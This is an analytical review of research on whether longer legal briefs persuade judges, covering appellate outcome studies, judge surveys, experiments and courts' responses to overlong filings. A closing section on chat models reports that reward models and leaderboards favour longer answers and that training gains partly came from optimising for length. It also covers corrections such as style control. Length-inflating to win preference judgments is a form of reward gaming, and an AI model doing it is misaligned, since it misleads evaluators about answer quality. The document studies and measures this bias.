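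Sisk and Heise used oral argument and publication as signs that a case was complex or important. But 79 per cent of the votes were cast in appeals where the court heard argument, so oral argument cannot separate a moderately complicated appeal from a very complicated one. Their controls for the type of issue and the stage of the case help, but the evidence in a contract dispute decided before trial can still fill one volume or twenty.

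This doesn't show that padding lowers appellants' chances of winning by five points, because confounding can also work in the other direction. If lawyers with hopeless appeals write at length because they try every argument they can think of, long briefs will look worse than they are, and a real benefit of fuller argument might not show up in the figures.

### Results from other circuits

Sisk and Heise later worked with the law professor Adam Samaha on a study of three courts. *Inputs and Outputs on Appeal* (Samaha, Heise and Sisk, 2020) combined the earlier Ninth Circuit data with new samples from the Second Circuit (New York and two neighbouring states) and the Eighth (much of the Midwest). They again found no evidence that shorter briefs are more persuasive. They called the evidence in favour of longer briefs "provocative", and said any real link would be in appellants' briefs, towards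 the upper end of the range of lengths.

The wording is justifiably more cautious than in 2015. The results varied between circuits, and some depended on how the researchers clustered the errors, the weakness described above. The study is also only partly a fresh test, because Sisk and Heise had already found the link in the data from a third of its courts.

Its most useful addition is a closer look at complexity. The 2015 confounding explanation holds only if complicated appeals are more likely to end in reversal. Samaha and colleagues found that this depends on the kind of complication. Judges voted to reverse more often when both sides had appealed, though not necessarily in favour of the side that appealed second. But complicated proceedings in the trial court may be associated with votes to affirm. If such proceedings also make briefs longer, they would hide part of any advantage long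 briefs have rather than create a false one.

The researchers also tested whether money could explain the link, since a rich client can pay for both a longer brief and better lawyers. But large law firms and large teams of lawyers did no better than others, all else being equal. Only the experience of the appellee's lead lawyer seemed to matter, as it had in 2015.

Another possible cause, which the researchers themselves raise, is that a longer brief may reflect an especially vulnerable trial court decision. An appellant's lawyer who finds four serious mistakes has more to write about than one who finds a single doubtful one. The effect of the mistakes is hard to separate from the effect of length, because judges learn of the mistakes largely from the brief. The mistakes make the brief longer, but the words describing them also help persuade the judges. Such data can't show whether a brief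 that explained the same four mistakes in 3,000 fewer words would have won just as often.

In a 2017 study, which he and his co-authors summarise in the later article, Samaha found that appellants with longer briefs won more votes, but those who raised more issues won fewer. If judges were merely impressed by volume, they might also reward a long list of complaints. The pattern fits better with the view that appellants gain by developing a few points fully. It also fits the possibility that lawyers with no strong point raise many weak ones. Length and the number of issues are different things, so advice to "write less" could mean cutting either.

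Morrison and Darby (2019), in *Testing — and Mostly Rejecting — the Folk Wisdom of the Effective Appellate Brief*, found neither pattern. They examined every Eighth Circuit case that produced an opinion in 2016 and tested common advice about briefs against the court's holdings and the types of opinion it issued. Most of the advice had no statistical support. *Does appellate folk wisdom hold up?* (2018), a blog post, quotes Morrison's summary that neither the overall length of the brief, the number of issues, nor the number of words used to state each issue was significantly related to success. Morrison concluded that lawyers should not write a shorter brief just because they have heard shorter briefs are better.

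This does not necessarily contradict the Ninth Circuit result, because a link can exist without being statistically significant. In a single year of one court's opinions, chance differences between cases could easily hide a moderate effect. The samples also differ, since Sisk and Heise took only civil appeals with lawyers on both sides, while Morrison and Darby took every case with an opinion. Neither result supports the claim that short briefs win more often.

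Morrison and Darby did find one pattern in the length of the argument section, the part of the brief that sets out the legal reasoning. The court was likely to issue a strong opinion whatever the section's length, but least likely when it ran to about 17 pages. Morrison suggests elsewhere that close cases lead to weaker opinions, and perhaps lawyers in close cases tend to write arguments of about that length. Because the pattern falls and then rises again, and was one of many they tested, it needs to be confirmed with other data before lawyers use it to plan their briefs.

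### Citations and length in the trial courts

Research on trial courts suggests that a brief's content matters more than its length. In *Does Lawyering Matter?* (2022), Tippett and colleagues studied 444 federal employment cases in which one side had asked for summary judgment, a ruling that decides a case without a trial. They trained a program on the briefs from some of the cases and tested how well it predicted the winners in others.

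The researchers scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing. Predictions based on a brief's length in sentences scored 0.056. Those based on the presence of the 100 most informative citations to earlier cases scored 0.401. The researchers conclude that longer briefs "fare slightly better", and that finding the right precedents matters far more.

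The second conclusion needs a qualification. Employers had filed 98 per cent of the motions, and judges granted 76 per cent of them, so a program could do well by recognising the employer's brief. Knowing only which side had filed the motion gave a score of 0.481, better than any of the citation measures. Most of the informative precedents favour employers, and a brief that cites them is probably an employer's. Tippett and colleagues therefore also tested the two sides separately. The best combination of citation measures scored 0.177 on briefs from the side asking for judgment and 0.189 on their opponents' briefs. These scores are much lower but not zero, so citations seem to contain some information beyond who wrote the brief.

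Their finding that filing more documents helps has a similar weakness. The side that asks for summary judgment normally files an opening brief and a reply, while its opponent needs the judge's permission to file a second brief. The number of documents therefore partly identifies the side that usually wins. The same would be true of length if employers' briefs were generally longer.

The paper acknowledges a deeper limit, which is that a brief reflects both the strength of the case and the skill of the lawyer, and researchers cannot separate the two from its text. For example, an employer's lawyer can cite a precedent about justified dismissals effectively only if the facts of the dismissal resemble those in the precedent.

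Too many citations can also hurt a brief. Morrison and Darby found that in the Eighth Circuit, citing more sources improved an appellant's prospects up to a point, between 43 and 50 sources depending on the measure of success, and lowered them beyond it. Tippett and colleagues found that five or more citations in a row harmed a brief. A citation count is therefore not a much safer guide to quality than a word count, even if the research behind well-chosen citations is valuable.

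### The Supreme Court

Researchers have found a clearer advantage to providing more text at the US Supreme Court. *What Social Science Can Teach Us Regarding Briefing*, by the political scientists Hazelton and Hinkle, reviews this work, including their own analysis of more than 26,000 briefs filed between 1984 and 2015. They report that the side with longer briefs, and with more of them, is more likely to win.

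Many of those briefs come from outsiders, known as amici curiae or "friends of the court", such as trade associations, states and campaign groups. The number of briefs on a side predicted success even after the researchers controlled for total word count. Hazelton and Hinkle take this to mean that briefs carry a signal as well as information, because an organisation that pays for one shows that it cares about the outcome. This is close to a shortcut explanation, since the justices would be responding to the brief's existence as well as its content.

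Briefs that overlapped with others on their side had more influence on the wording of the Court's opinion than briefs with new material, even though lawyers and judges often complain about amicus briefs that merely repeat a party's arguments, and the Court's rules strongly discourage them. This doesn't show that repetition persuades, because Hazelton and Hinkle measured influence by cosine similarity, a score that compares how often two texts use the same words. A brief that keeps to the central subject of the case will resemble any opinion on that subject, whether or not the brief persuaded the justices. Longer briefs can also score higher simply because a short text lacks many of the words that a long opinion uses.

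On the same measure, amicus briefs had more in common with the opinion as they cited more Supreme Court precedents, up to about 90, and less beyond that. That figure is not comparable with Morrison and Darby's 43 to 50 sources, which concerned success on appeal in a different court.

Hazelton and Hinkle also estimated how much a side could gain by improving everything within its control, including the number of words, the citations and the choice of lawyers. Moving every feature from a low value to a high one raised the estimated chance of winning by 40 percentage points when other circumstances were favourable, and by 68 points when they were unfavourable. They call this gain "well worth the effort". But neither estimate is statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.21 and 0.07), and neither separates the effect of length from that of the other features.

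Corley and Feldman (2023), in *Does Quality Matter?*, studied Supreme Court justices' votes in 489 cases from 1970 to 1994. They compared how many of the Court's precedents each side cited, controlling for the justices' ideology, the lawyers' standing, and the quality of the oral arguments, as graded by Justice Harry Blackmun in court. With every measure at its average, a justice had a 62 per cent chance of voting for the petitioner, the party that asked the Court to take the case. When the petitioner's lead in precedents was about 20 above average, the chance rose to 68.7 per cent.

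Their statistical model, unlike Sisk and Heise's, accounted for the correlation between votes in the same case, but it did not include brief length. A longer brief has room for more precedents, so the advantage they attribute to legal authority could partly come from length. Similarly, in studies that count only words, the apparent advantage of length could partly come from legal authority. A 2017 study by Hazelton, Hinkle and Spriggs, which Corley and Feldman quote, found that more words and more citations were both associated with more votes.

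These results do not carry over easily to ordinary appeals, because the Supreme Court overturns about two-thirds of the decisions it reviews, while most ordinary appeals end in affirmance. Complexity may also have a different effect in the Supreme Court. Hazelton and Hinkle treat a long lower-court opinion as a sign of a complex case, and found that it made justices less likely to vote for the petitioner. Sisk and Heise's explanation depends on complexity having the opposite effect, but it was meant only for civil appeals in lower courts.

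### Readability is a different measure

Several researchers have asked whether easily readable briefs win, and readers sometimes take their answers as evidence about length. Readability formulas ignore the length of the document. The best-known, the Flesch Reading Ease score, uses only averages:

score = 206.835 − 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 1.015 × (words per sentence)

A higher score means easier text. Repeating every paragraph of a brief would double its length but leave the score unchanged, so the formula cannot detect that kind of padding.

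Long and Christensen (2011), in *Does the Readability of Your Brief Affect Your Chance of Winning*, applied the readability formula to 882 briefs from state supreme courts, federal courts of appeals and the US Supreme Court, and found no significant relationship with the outcome. This may be partly because the briefs hardly differed in readability. Average scores for each side in each kind of court fell between about 33 and 36, which is difficult prose but well within a judge's ability. If nearly all lawyers write at the same level, a study of their briefs can't show much about how a much simpler or much more obscure brief would fare.

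Corley and Feldman used a broader measure, the score that the editing program BriefCatch gives for concise, well-connected and direct writing. That score also had no association with the justices' votes, and a second program, Grammarly, gave much the same result. Hazelton and Hinkle found that readability did not affect who won at the Supreme Court, though the opinion more closely resembled the more readable side's briefs. They also cite evidence from trial courts that more readable briefs supporting summary judgment succeed more often, especially in federal court. But a lawyer with a simple, strong case may find it easier to write simply, so clearer sentences may not be why those motions succeeded.

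## What judges say about padding and what they do about it

In Sisk and Heise's sample from the Ninth Circuit, appellants who filed longer briefs won more often. Yet years earlier Kozinski (1992), a judge of that court, had warned lawyers that a long brief is a good way to lose. In *The Wrong Stuff*, a comic lecture on how to throw an appeal, he advised them to start with "a fat brief" and to ask for 75, 90 or 125 pages where the rules allowed 50. Many other judges give the same warning more seriously. Their reasons differ, and some fit the outcome studies better than others.

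### Why judges think long briefs fail

Kozinski says judges take length as a sign of a weak case. In his account, a lawyer who asks for extra pages reveals that the client has no argument simple enough to put directly, and judges who see a lot of words think "LOSER, LOSER". But Sisk and Heise found that appellants with longer briefs won more often in his court, when they should have lost more often if his colleagues had relied heavily on this sign. Either the judges gave length little weight, or something else in the long briefs outweighed it.

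In a 2006 interview quoted in *Bryan Garner on Words*, Supreme Court Justice Stephen Breyer said he groaned at a 50-page brief but took a 30-page one as a sign that the lawyer was confident the law was on the client's side.

Another reason is that judges pay less attention to each page of a long brief. *19 Tips from 19 Years on the Appellate Bench* (Wald, 1999) draws on about 2,600 D.C. Circuit appeals. Wald writes that many judges check a document's length before reading it, then read long ones fast and short ones slowly. They have time to read each brief only once, so a point they don't remember from that reading is lost.

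The workload makes this plausible. *A Few Words about Word Limits (in Complex Appeals)* (Rokosky, 2026) cites an estimate that a judge reads 72 briefs, or 3,000 pages, for one week of arguments. At Rokosky's assumed speed of 260 words, or about one page, a minute, that takes 50 hours, not counting time spent reading the record or looking up precedents.

Wald also says that long briefs irritate judges: "The more paper you throw at us, the meaner we get". The irritation is worst when a lawyer keeps adding arguments. By the third or fourth, Wald says, judges start to presume that the trial court was right, and each further argument meets more resistance. This part of Wald's advice agrees with Samaha's finding that appellants who raised more issues won fewer votes.

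A fourth reason concerns the writer. *Length Matters* (Shatz 2020) quotes a 1989 First Circuit decision suggesting that shorter briefs help most because "the discipline of compression" forces lawyers to explain exactly what happened and why the law supports them. If so, a lawyer who merely deletes the last ten pages would not get the benefit, because it comes from the work of cutting.

The remark about brief length that lawyers repeat most readily comes from Chief Justice John Roberts, who said he had never put down a brief and wished it "had been longer". *From the Editor* (2010), which introduces a volume of interviews with Supreme Court justices, quotes the remark. It is good evidence of what Roberts enjoys reading, but he doesn't mention how he votes.

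### What larger groups of judges report

Judges who lecture on writing may feel more strongly about it than their colleagues do. For *Common Knowledge About Appellate Briefs*, Lewis (2004) surveyed a wider group, sending 86 questions to every state and federal appellate judge in New England and New York. About 56 per cent of the New England judges and 39 per cent of the New York judges replied, so most questions got roughly eighty answers.

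Lewis asked judges how often briefs were unusually long for the complexity of their issues, which is closer to asking about padding than asking whether briefs are too long. The judges reported this most often in civil appeals, where many put it at 21 to 30 per cent of briefs and a smaller group put it at more than half. Judges who chose the 21 to 30 per cent band thought at least seven in ten civil briefs were not unusually long for their issues, which is a milder complaint than the judges' speeches would suggest.

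The survey also checks Kozinski's claim that nobody reads long block quotations. Lewis asked judges whether they tend to skim quotations of more than six or seven lines, on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). The average answer was 2.78, which is slight agreement. They more clearly preferred short quotations or a paraphrase, with an average of 2.10, but by their own account many still read the long ones.

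The federal judges surveyed in Robbins-Tiscione (2002), *The Inside Scoop*, complained of redundant and weak arguments that distract from the good ones. Only 56 per cent said that lawyers always or usually make their client's best arguments, and 58 per cent rated the legal analysis "good", below "very good" and "excellent". Robbins-Tiscione concludes that judges want shorter, harder-hitting briefs. The answers suggest that they also want more analysis, so cutting words would address only part of their complaint.

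The largest survey is by Ross Guberman, who trains lawyers in writing. Legal Writing Pro's *Judges Speak Out*, Guberman's own account, says he surveyed thousands of judges, from state trial courts to the Supreme Court. The State Bar of Texas' *Judges Speaking Softly* says the resulting paper drew on more than a thousand. Guberman built the answers into BriefCatch, the editing program whose style score had no association with Supreme Court votes in Corley and Feldman's study. That study offers a rare comparison of judges' stated preferences with their votes, though the score measures style rather than length.

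Nearly all the judges interviewed for *How to Write So Judges Will Like You*, a guide from the law firm Adams and Reese, named dishonesty rather than length as the most serious fault they see.

### Experiments with judges and court staff

People do not always choose what they say they prefer. In *Persuading Judges*, Flammer (2010) cites a study in which college English teachers gave higher marks to papers with complicated sentences than to simply written ones. A few researchers have therefore shown judges different versions of a legal text and recorded their reactions.

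In the earliest of these tests, in 1987, Harrington and Kimble asked judges in Michigan to choose between plain and traditional wording in six pairs of very short passages, some only a sentence long. The judges preferred the plain version 85 per cent of the time, and judges in Florida and Louisiana later gave almost the same result. But preferring the plain version of a short passage doesn't show that a judge would find a whole argument more persuasive in plain wording.

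Benson and Kessler came closer in the same year. According to Flammer, they tested ten judges and 33 research attorneys, the lawyers who help judges prepare cases, at a California appeal court in Los Angeles. Some participants read two paragraphs from real briefs in "legalese", the stiff, archaic style of traditional legal documents, while others read the same paragraphs in plain English. Each person saw only one version and answered 22 questions about it. Those who read the legalese found it less persuasive, and they thought its author less believable and less likely to work for a prestigious firm.

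Flammer objects that ten judges are too few and that most participants were not judges. The second objection matters less than it seems, because a staff lawyer's reaction to a brief may be the one that counts. Wald reports that in the late 1990s the D.C. Circuit disposed of over 40 per cent of its cases without argument, usually following a memorandum by a staff lawyer. In those cases, she says, judges rarely read the briefs in full. The greater weakness for the question of length is that the experiment used paragraph-length passages, which are too short to produce the fatigue that Wald describes.

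Flammer's own experiment used longer texts and many more judges. He posted packets to 800 state and federal judges, and 292 replied. Each packet contained two versions of an excerpt from a response to a request to suspend an order in a bankruptcy case. Flammer asked the judges which version was more persuasive. One version was always in legalese, and the other was in either plain English or a deliberately informal style with contractions. He reversed the order in half the packets to cancel out any tendency to favour whichever text came first.

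| Version | Length | Average sentence | Judges who preferred it to the legalese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legalese | 3¼ pages | 25.2 words | – |
| Plain English | 2½ pages | 17.8 words | 66% of 149 |
| Informal | 2 pages | 16.3 words | 58% of 139 |

Judges preferred the shorter text in both comparisons, and several mentioned brevity in their comments. One wrote that the convoluted style of the legalese had led to "skimming for its essence". This matches Wald's account of lost attention, and it comes from a judge who had just read the document. But the versions also differed in their headings, lists, topic sentences and opening formula, so the result cannot be credited to length.

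The two versions also differ in content. Flammer says the legalese and plain versions cite the same cases, but the legalese cites Michigan Coalition v. Griepentrog, which the plain version leaves out. Both mention that a judge had praised the lawyers' filings, but only the plain version explains that the opponent was treating the compliment as a sign that his appeal would succeed. So the plain version may have won partly because its argument was more complete.

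The informal version was the shortest, but it did slightly worse than the plain one, and many judges objected to its contractions. If length alone had decided the judges' preferences, the informal version should have done best. The eight-point gap could easily be chance in groups of this size, so it is weak evidence either way.

*Research on Persuasive Legal Writing* describes an experiment in which Kenneth Chestek sent 95 judges, court staff, practising lawyers and law professors two briefs for the same party in a fictional case. One contained only legal argument, and the other also told a story about people trying to overcome an obstacle. Sixty-four per cent found the brief with the story more persuasive. A lawyer who cuts the human background to save words might therefore make the brief less persuasive, although the experiment tested the kind of material rather than the amount.

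The main gap in the court evidence is that none of these experiments varied length alone. A researcher could fill it cheaply with Flammer's method by mailing judges a lean and a padded version of the same argument in alternating order. Judges comparing samples at leisure would not be deciding a real appeal at the end of a 50-hour reading week, so the full effect of fatigue might not appear. But the test would at least separate a dislike of padding from a dislike of archaic prose.

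### Refusing to read the rest

Judges can refuse an overlong brief, but refusing it makes work for the court, as set out in the Ninth Circuit's *Saul Cuevas v. James Hartley* (2016). California's lawyers, defending a prison warden against an inmate's appeal, asked to replace their earlier brief with one over the length limit. Two of the three judges allowed it because the case was complicated and the earlier brief had answered only a short filing that the inmate wrote without a lawyer.

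Kozinski dissented. The court had asked for new briefs because of one recent decision, which the state discussed in three pages, yet its brief was 14 pages longer than before. He thought the state had filed it "because it thought it could get away with it". He said lawyers wait until the deadline and then file an oversized brief together with a request for permission. If the court refuses, it has no brief from one side and has to rearrange its schedule, so it usually gives in. This leaves lawyers who complied with the limit worse off. Kozinski said he would stop reading at page 66, where the brief reached the 14,000-word limit, unless the state filed a shorter one within seven days.

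Above the Law's *Judge Kozinski Won't Read Your Fat or Chubby Brief* (2016) was among the first reports on the dissent. A follow-up on the same site listed the law professor William Baude among the critics and Ian Samuel, a former Kozinski clerk, among the defenders. *Judge Kozinski on overlength briefs in the Ninth Circuit* (2016), a post on the lawyer's blog The UCL Practitioner, accepted the lesson about word limits but objected to Kozinski's phrase "sly lawyers" because "sly" amounts to an accusation of dishonesty.

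A more serious objection is that a cut-off removes whatever comes last, whether or not it is padding. A brief could keep 60 pages of repetition and lose its only original argument. Lawyers who expect the cut-off can put their best points first, but the client suffers if they don't. Above the Law reported that Arizona soon asked for the same treatment in White v. Ryan, a death penalty case in which the prisoner's lawyers had filed 37,031 words against a limit of 21,000. Arizona suggested that the judges stop reading at the limit. That would have saved the court time, but Arizona would not have had to defeat any argument in the last 16,000 words, and the prisoner, who stood to lose from this, had not chosen the length.

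Trial judges face the same problem. Shatz describes a railway case in Maine in which the court relaxed its 20-page limit and received a 240-page brief. The judge called it "outrageously long" and suspected that such briefs are meant to wear down the other party or the court. In September 2025 Judge Steven Merryday, of a federal trial court in Florida, struck out President Trump's 85-page complaint against the New York Times and allowed a replacement of no more than 40 pages. Unlike a brief, a complaint starts a lawsuit by telling the defendant what the claims are, and the federal rules require it to be "short and plain". Merryday's order enforces that requirement, so it is not evidence about whether long arguments persuade.

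Language models will probably worsen the imbalance Kozinski described. A lawyer, or a litigant without one, can now generate 14 more pages in a minute or two, but a judge needs as long as before to read them and perhaps longer to check them. A brief's length is also becoming weaker evidence of how much work went into the case.

### The penalty for saying too little

Guberman wrote in a 2025 article, quoted by Rokosky, that judges rarely if ever complain that a brief is too short. They do complain when an argument is too short. In United States v. Dunkel (1991), the Seventh Circuit held that a "skeletal" argument, one that amounts to a bare assertion, does not preserve a claim, so the court treats the point as though the lawyer had never raised it. The court wrote, "Judges are not like pigs, hunting for truffles buried in briefs."

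Three years earlier the same court had warned in Fleming v. Kane County that good arguments may be "lost amid the mass of detail" in an overlong brief. The two rulings are compatible, because a judge has to search for the argument when a brief says too much or too little. Together they favour a brief that develops a few points fully. They offer less help to a lawyer who has six arguments and cannot tell which will matter.

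Wald urged lawyers to be short and punchy but added that "everything that counts has to be in there", and admitted that this might seem inconsistent. The D.C. Circuit had grown stricter about points missing from the first brief, and seldom let a lawyer add one at the hearing, even in reply to a judge's question. Wald still advised confident lawyers to keep their one or two best arguments and drop the other nine or ten, since the risk of dropping a winner was "theoretical only" in most cases. The appellate lawyers Frey and Englert, whom Sisk and Heise quote, were more cautious, saying that a complex issue or a large number of issues may need longer treatment.

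The right length also varies widely with the task. Shatz recalls helping with a seven-page opening brief in March 2019 that won a reversal and, less than two weeks later, a successful 376-page answer to two very long petitions.

### Why judges' complaints and appeal results can both be right

Judges may dislike a long brief and still vote for the side that filed it. One federal appellate judge told Flammer that the outcome depends entirely on the merits, and that judges on that court had sided with a litigant who had no lawyer and filed a handwritten brief. If most judges set their annoyance aside, long briefs would lose no votes because of it. Or long briefs may lose a few votes by annoying judges but gain more through the facts and precedents they include. Surveys can't distinguish these possibilities, because a judge may not know whether irritation affected a decision, or may be reluctant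 to admit that it did.

Judges and lawyers also have different interests. Suppose that the lawyers in 100 appeals each add a 1,000-word argument, and that it changes the result in two of them. At 260 words a minute, with three judges on each panel, the judges in all 100 appeals spend a combined 19 hours or so reading the additions. They could honestly say that briefs are too long, because 98 of the arguments wasted their time. But each client gained a two per cent chance of winning an appeal that would otherwise have failed, and did none of the reading. Leaving the argument out would help the client only if including it lowered the chance of winning on the rest of the brief by more than that, and no study has measured whether it does.

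## Length in human preference data and on leaderboards

Researchers who study appeals have to compare different cases, but developers of chat models have hundreds of thousands of recorded choices between two answers to the same prompt. Because nobody varied the length of these answers on purpose, the records are better evidence of how often longer answers win than of why they win.

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues used human comparisons to train a model to write summaries, and found that part of the preference for its summaries was associated with their length. In 2023 Singhal and colleagues found that length alone explained much of the behaviour of reward models. According to Wang and colleagues, the 2023 study showed that answers grew longer from one round of training to the next, and that optimising for length produced a large part of the gains usually credited to training on preferences.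 Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

### How often the longer answer wins

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) examined 155,577 of these votes and found that the shorter answer won 40.3 per cent of the time. The longer answer won at most 59.7 per cent of the time, because some pairs may have been equal in length. That is close to the 60 to 40 preference that could, in theory, train a policy to almost always write the longer answer.

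In other datasets, the chosen and rejected answers differ little in length. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that in the preference data for Tülu 3, an open family of chat models, the chosen answers averaged 443.9 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the rejected ones 441.3. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports an average gap of 2.87 words in the human preference data it analysed.

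Evaluators may favor longer answers even when the average length gap between chosen and rejected answers is near zero. If the chosen answer is 20 words longer in nine pairs and 180 words shorter in the tenth, the average gap is zero, although the longer answer won nine times out of ten. Something similar can happen when weak models write some of the answers. In a dataset built from small models for *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, the rejected answers were longer on average, perhaps because such models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the maximum length. An evaluator who rejects these repetitive answers may still prefer the longer of two normal ones.

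The pattern also depends on the task. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on long pieces of writing. Most of the answers are between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens long, and the shorter ones are noticeably more common among the rejected answers. By contrast, *ProDS* (2025) reports that on the WizardLM test prompts, the answers GPT-4 preferred were 7 per cent shorter than the ones it rejected.

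The preference for length also depends on who is judging, but not simply on whether the judge is a person or a model. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) used GPT-4 to represent the tastes of imagined users. Chosen and rejected answers were about equally long overall, but the choices made for an "AI professor" clearly favoured longer ones, perhaps because GPT-4 represented professors as wanting every detail. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 choices by more than 700 clinicians between answers to medical questions, and found that the answers these human experts preferred were also systematically longer.

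Developers can also reverse the pattern without meaning to. Driss and colleagues tested methods that estimate how much each pair would help a reward model judge science, mathematics and programming, and then keep only the most promising pairs. One method, TracIn, kept 10 per cent of the Arena pairs, and the shorter answer had won in 80.6 per cent of those kept. A reward model trained on this subset had a loss of 1.739 on new pairs, worse than the 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) that a model would get by scoring every pair as a tie. The 80.6 per cent figure shows that the length pattern in a dataset partly reflects how someone filtered it, but Driss and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot establish whether the skew in length caused the poor result.

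### What the extra words may be doing

Wang and colleagues attribute the correlation mostly to raters taking a shortcut. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reward models learn to favor length because longer answers in the training data also tend to be more comprehensive.

Pairs that people judged equally good provide a better test of length bias than the overall win rate. In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) turned answers from Chatbot Arena conversations into speech and asked several AI models that process audio to choose between them. When human voters had called a tie and one answer was at least five tokens longer, every model favoured the longer answer (p < 0.01). If the voters were right, the extra words had not made those answers better. A tie is only a rough measure of equal quality, though, because a voter may call one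 after skimming both answers and missing a useful detail.

Chiang and Lee (2024), summarised in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026), report a more striking case. They used questions that looked like arithmetic problems but already contained the answer. GPT-4, acting as the judge, systematically preferred long answers even when the long answer was wrong and the short one right, a preference that useful information cannot explain.

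Hu and colleagues (2024) defend a version of the information explanation. As Borisov and colleagues describe it, Hu's group splits an answer's chance of winning into "desirability", which does not depend on length, and "information mass", which does. Hu's group argues that longer answers win mainly because they have more information mass.

Hu and colleagues measure information mass by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the answer is to someone who already has the question. If each new sentence could equally well have been any of eight, it carries three bits of information (2³ = 8), and ten such sentences carry 30 bits. Repeating all ten doubles the length but adds no bits, because the reader could have predicted every word. If evaluators respond to information mass, crude repetition should help an answer very little.

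However, unpredictable text isn't always useful. A wrong date can carry as many bits as the right one, so correctness has to count as part of desirability. A true fact that nobody asked for also carries information, so even if Hu and colleagues are right that evaluators respond to more than word count, some of the information evaluators respond to may still be padding.

The clinicians' choices don't clearly support either view. Elhassan and colleagues used different groups of features to predict the choice in 5,168 comparisons with complete ratings. They measured each prediction with a pseudo-R², which is 0 if the features do not help and approaches 1 as the prediction becomes perfect. Accuracy and harmlessness, as rated by the clinicians, scored 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness together scored 0.588, and they conclude that "surface" features explain slightly more of the preference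 than safety does.

That label is questionable, because a medical answer that leaves out a warning sign lacks important information. Length was not scored separately, so the result fits both the information explanation and the shortcut explanation. The two groups of features also overlap heavily, since all the features together scored only 0.731. Because the same clinician chose the winner and rated both answers, an overall preference for one answer could have raised all its ratings.

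The ratings are more informative about when length might matter. Clinicians chose an answer they had rated as less accurate in only 2.1 per cent of comparisons. But in 39 per cent, they had rated the chosen answer no more accurate than the other, so they must have chosen it for some other reason. If these clinicians used length as a shortcut, they probably used it mostly to break ties and seldom to override their own accuracy ratings. The audio models' preference for longer answers in tied pairs fits this pattern.

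There is also some sign of confounding by the strength of the model that wrote the answer. In *Long-form RewardBench*, many of the chosen answers come from proprietary models, which are generally thought to be larger and better trained, while most rejected answers come from smaller ones. The preferred explanation in the benchmark's documentation is that longer answers often contain more useful information.

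Confounding can also hide a preference for length. Borisov and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that models tend to write more when they are uncertain and that their wordy answers are often less accurate. If evaluators notice some of the errors, long answers will win less often, and the evaluators' preference for length will look weaker than it is. Hopeless appeals may similarly produce long briefs.

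### Adjusting a leaderboard for length

A leaderboard ranks models by how often they win, so a preference for length distorts the ranking only if some models write more than others. The audio model GPT-4o-Audio ranked systems much as people did, with a correlation above 0.9, despite its bias towards longer answers. Manakul and colleagues say this is because ties made up only about a fifth of the data and the bias did not favour any particular system. On Chatbot Arena, however, several models seemed to rank highly partly because of their style.

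In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the organisation then behind the site, introduced a correction called style control. The ordinary Arena ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, but gives a strength to each chat model instead of a score to each answer. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain, style control adds terms for the style of the two answers. With length alone, the formula is

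log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), where p is A's chance of winning. The regression estimates γ, the effect of length, together with the models' strengths. Dividing the length difference by the combined length makes it relative, so a gap of 20 tokens counts as about 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. The full version has similar terms for headers, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect.

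The formula was right to include formatting because voters may like it for its own sake. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied a sample from Skywork, a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of two answers was structured, for example as a list, annotators chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. Longer answers have more room for lists and headers, so a formula that included only length could attribute the effect of formatting to length.

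Li and colleagues controlled for length so that they could measure the effects of other factors. Sisk and Heise used the same kind of regression to isolate the effect of length itself, by controlling for other factors.

Suppose that model A beats model B in 62 per cent of votes. The log-odds are log(0.62/0.38), or 0.49. A's answers are also one unit longer, where a unit is some standard gap in length, and the fitted effect of length is 0.50 per unit. Subtracting the length effect leaves 0.49 − 0.50 = −0.01, which corresponds to a win rate of about 50 per cent, so the two models look equally good after the adjustment.

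The regression can separate length from strength because a model's answers vary in length. If model A beats model B more often when A's answer is much longer than when the two are about the same length, the regression attributes the difference to length. But the data don't show whether A padded its longer answers or had more to say.

If the extra length was useful information, the adjustment takes away credit that A earned. The votes could be exactly the same in each of these cases:

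| A's extra length | Effect the adjustment should remove | A's fair win rate | A's adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All padding | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| Half of its effect from padding, half from useful information | 0.25 | 56% | 50% |
| All useful information | 0 | 62% | 50% |

Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that sets out its steps may be both longer and better. They propose randomised trials to measure the effect of length, since a regression on recorded votes cannot isolate it. The adjustment can also remove too little. If uncertain models write long, poor answers, voters will seem to like length less than they do, and the estimate of γ will be too low.

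A single γ also averages over very different tasks. Readers may want extra words in an essay but not in the answer to a simple factual question. A model that writes at length only where readers benefit can lose as much credit as one that writes at length everywhere, if both differ in length from their opponents by the same amount on average.

Despite these weaknesses, the first results were useful because they showed how much the ranking depended on style. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts. One would expect larger models to overtake small, wordy ones like this if the adjustment had removed mostly style.

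AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with reference answers, had already made a similar correction. Dubois and colleagues (2024) fitted a regression that predicted the judge's choices partly from length, then removed the length term to calculate a length-controlled win rate. This rate estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. According to Borisov and colleagues, the change made the benchmark harder to manipulate with verbosity and brought its rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena. The Arena did not yet control for style, so the closer match suggests that the LLM judge had favoured length more than human voters did.

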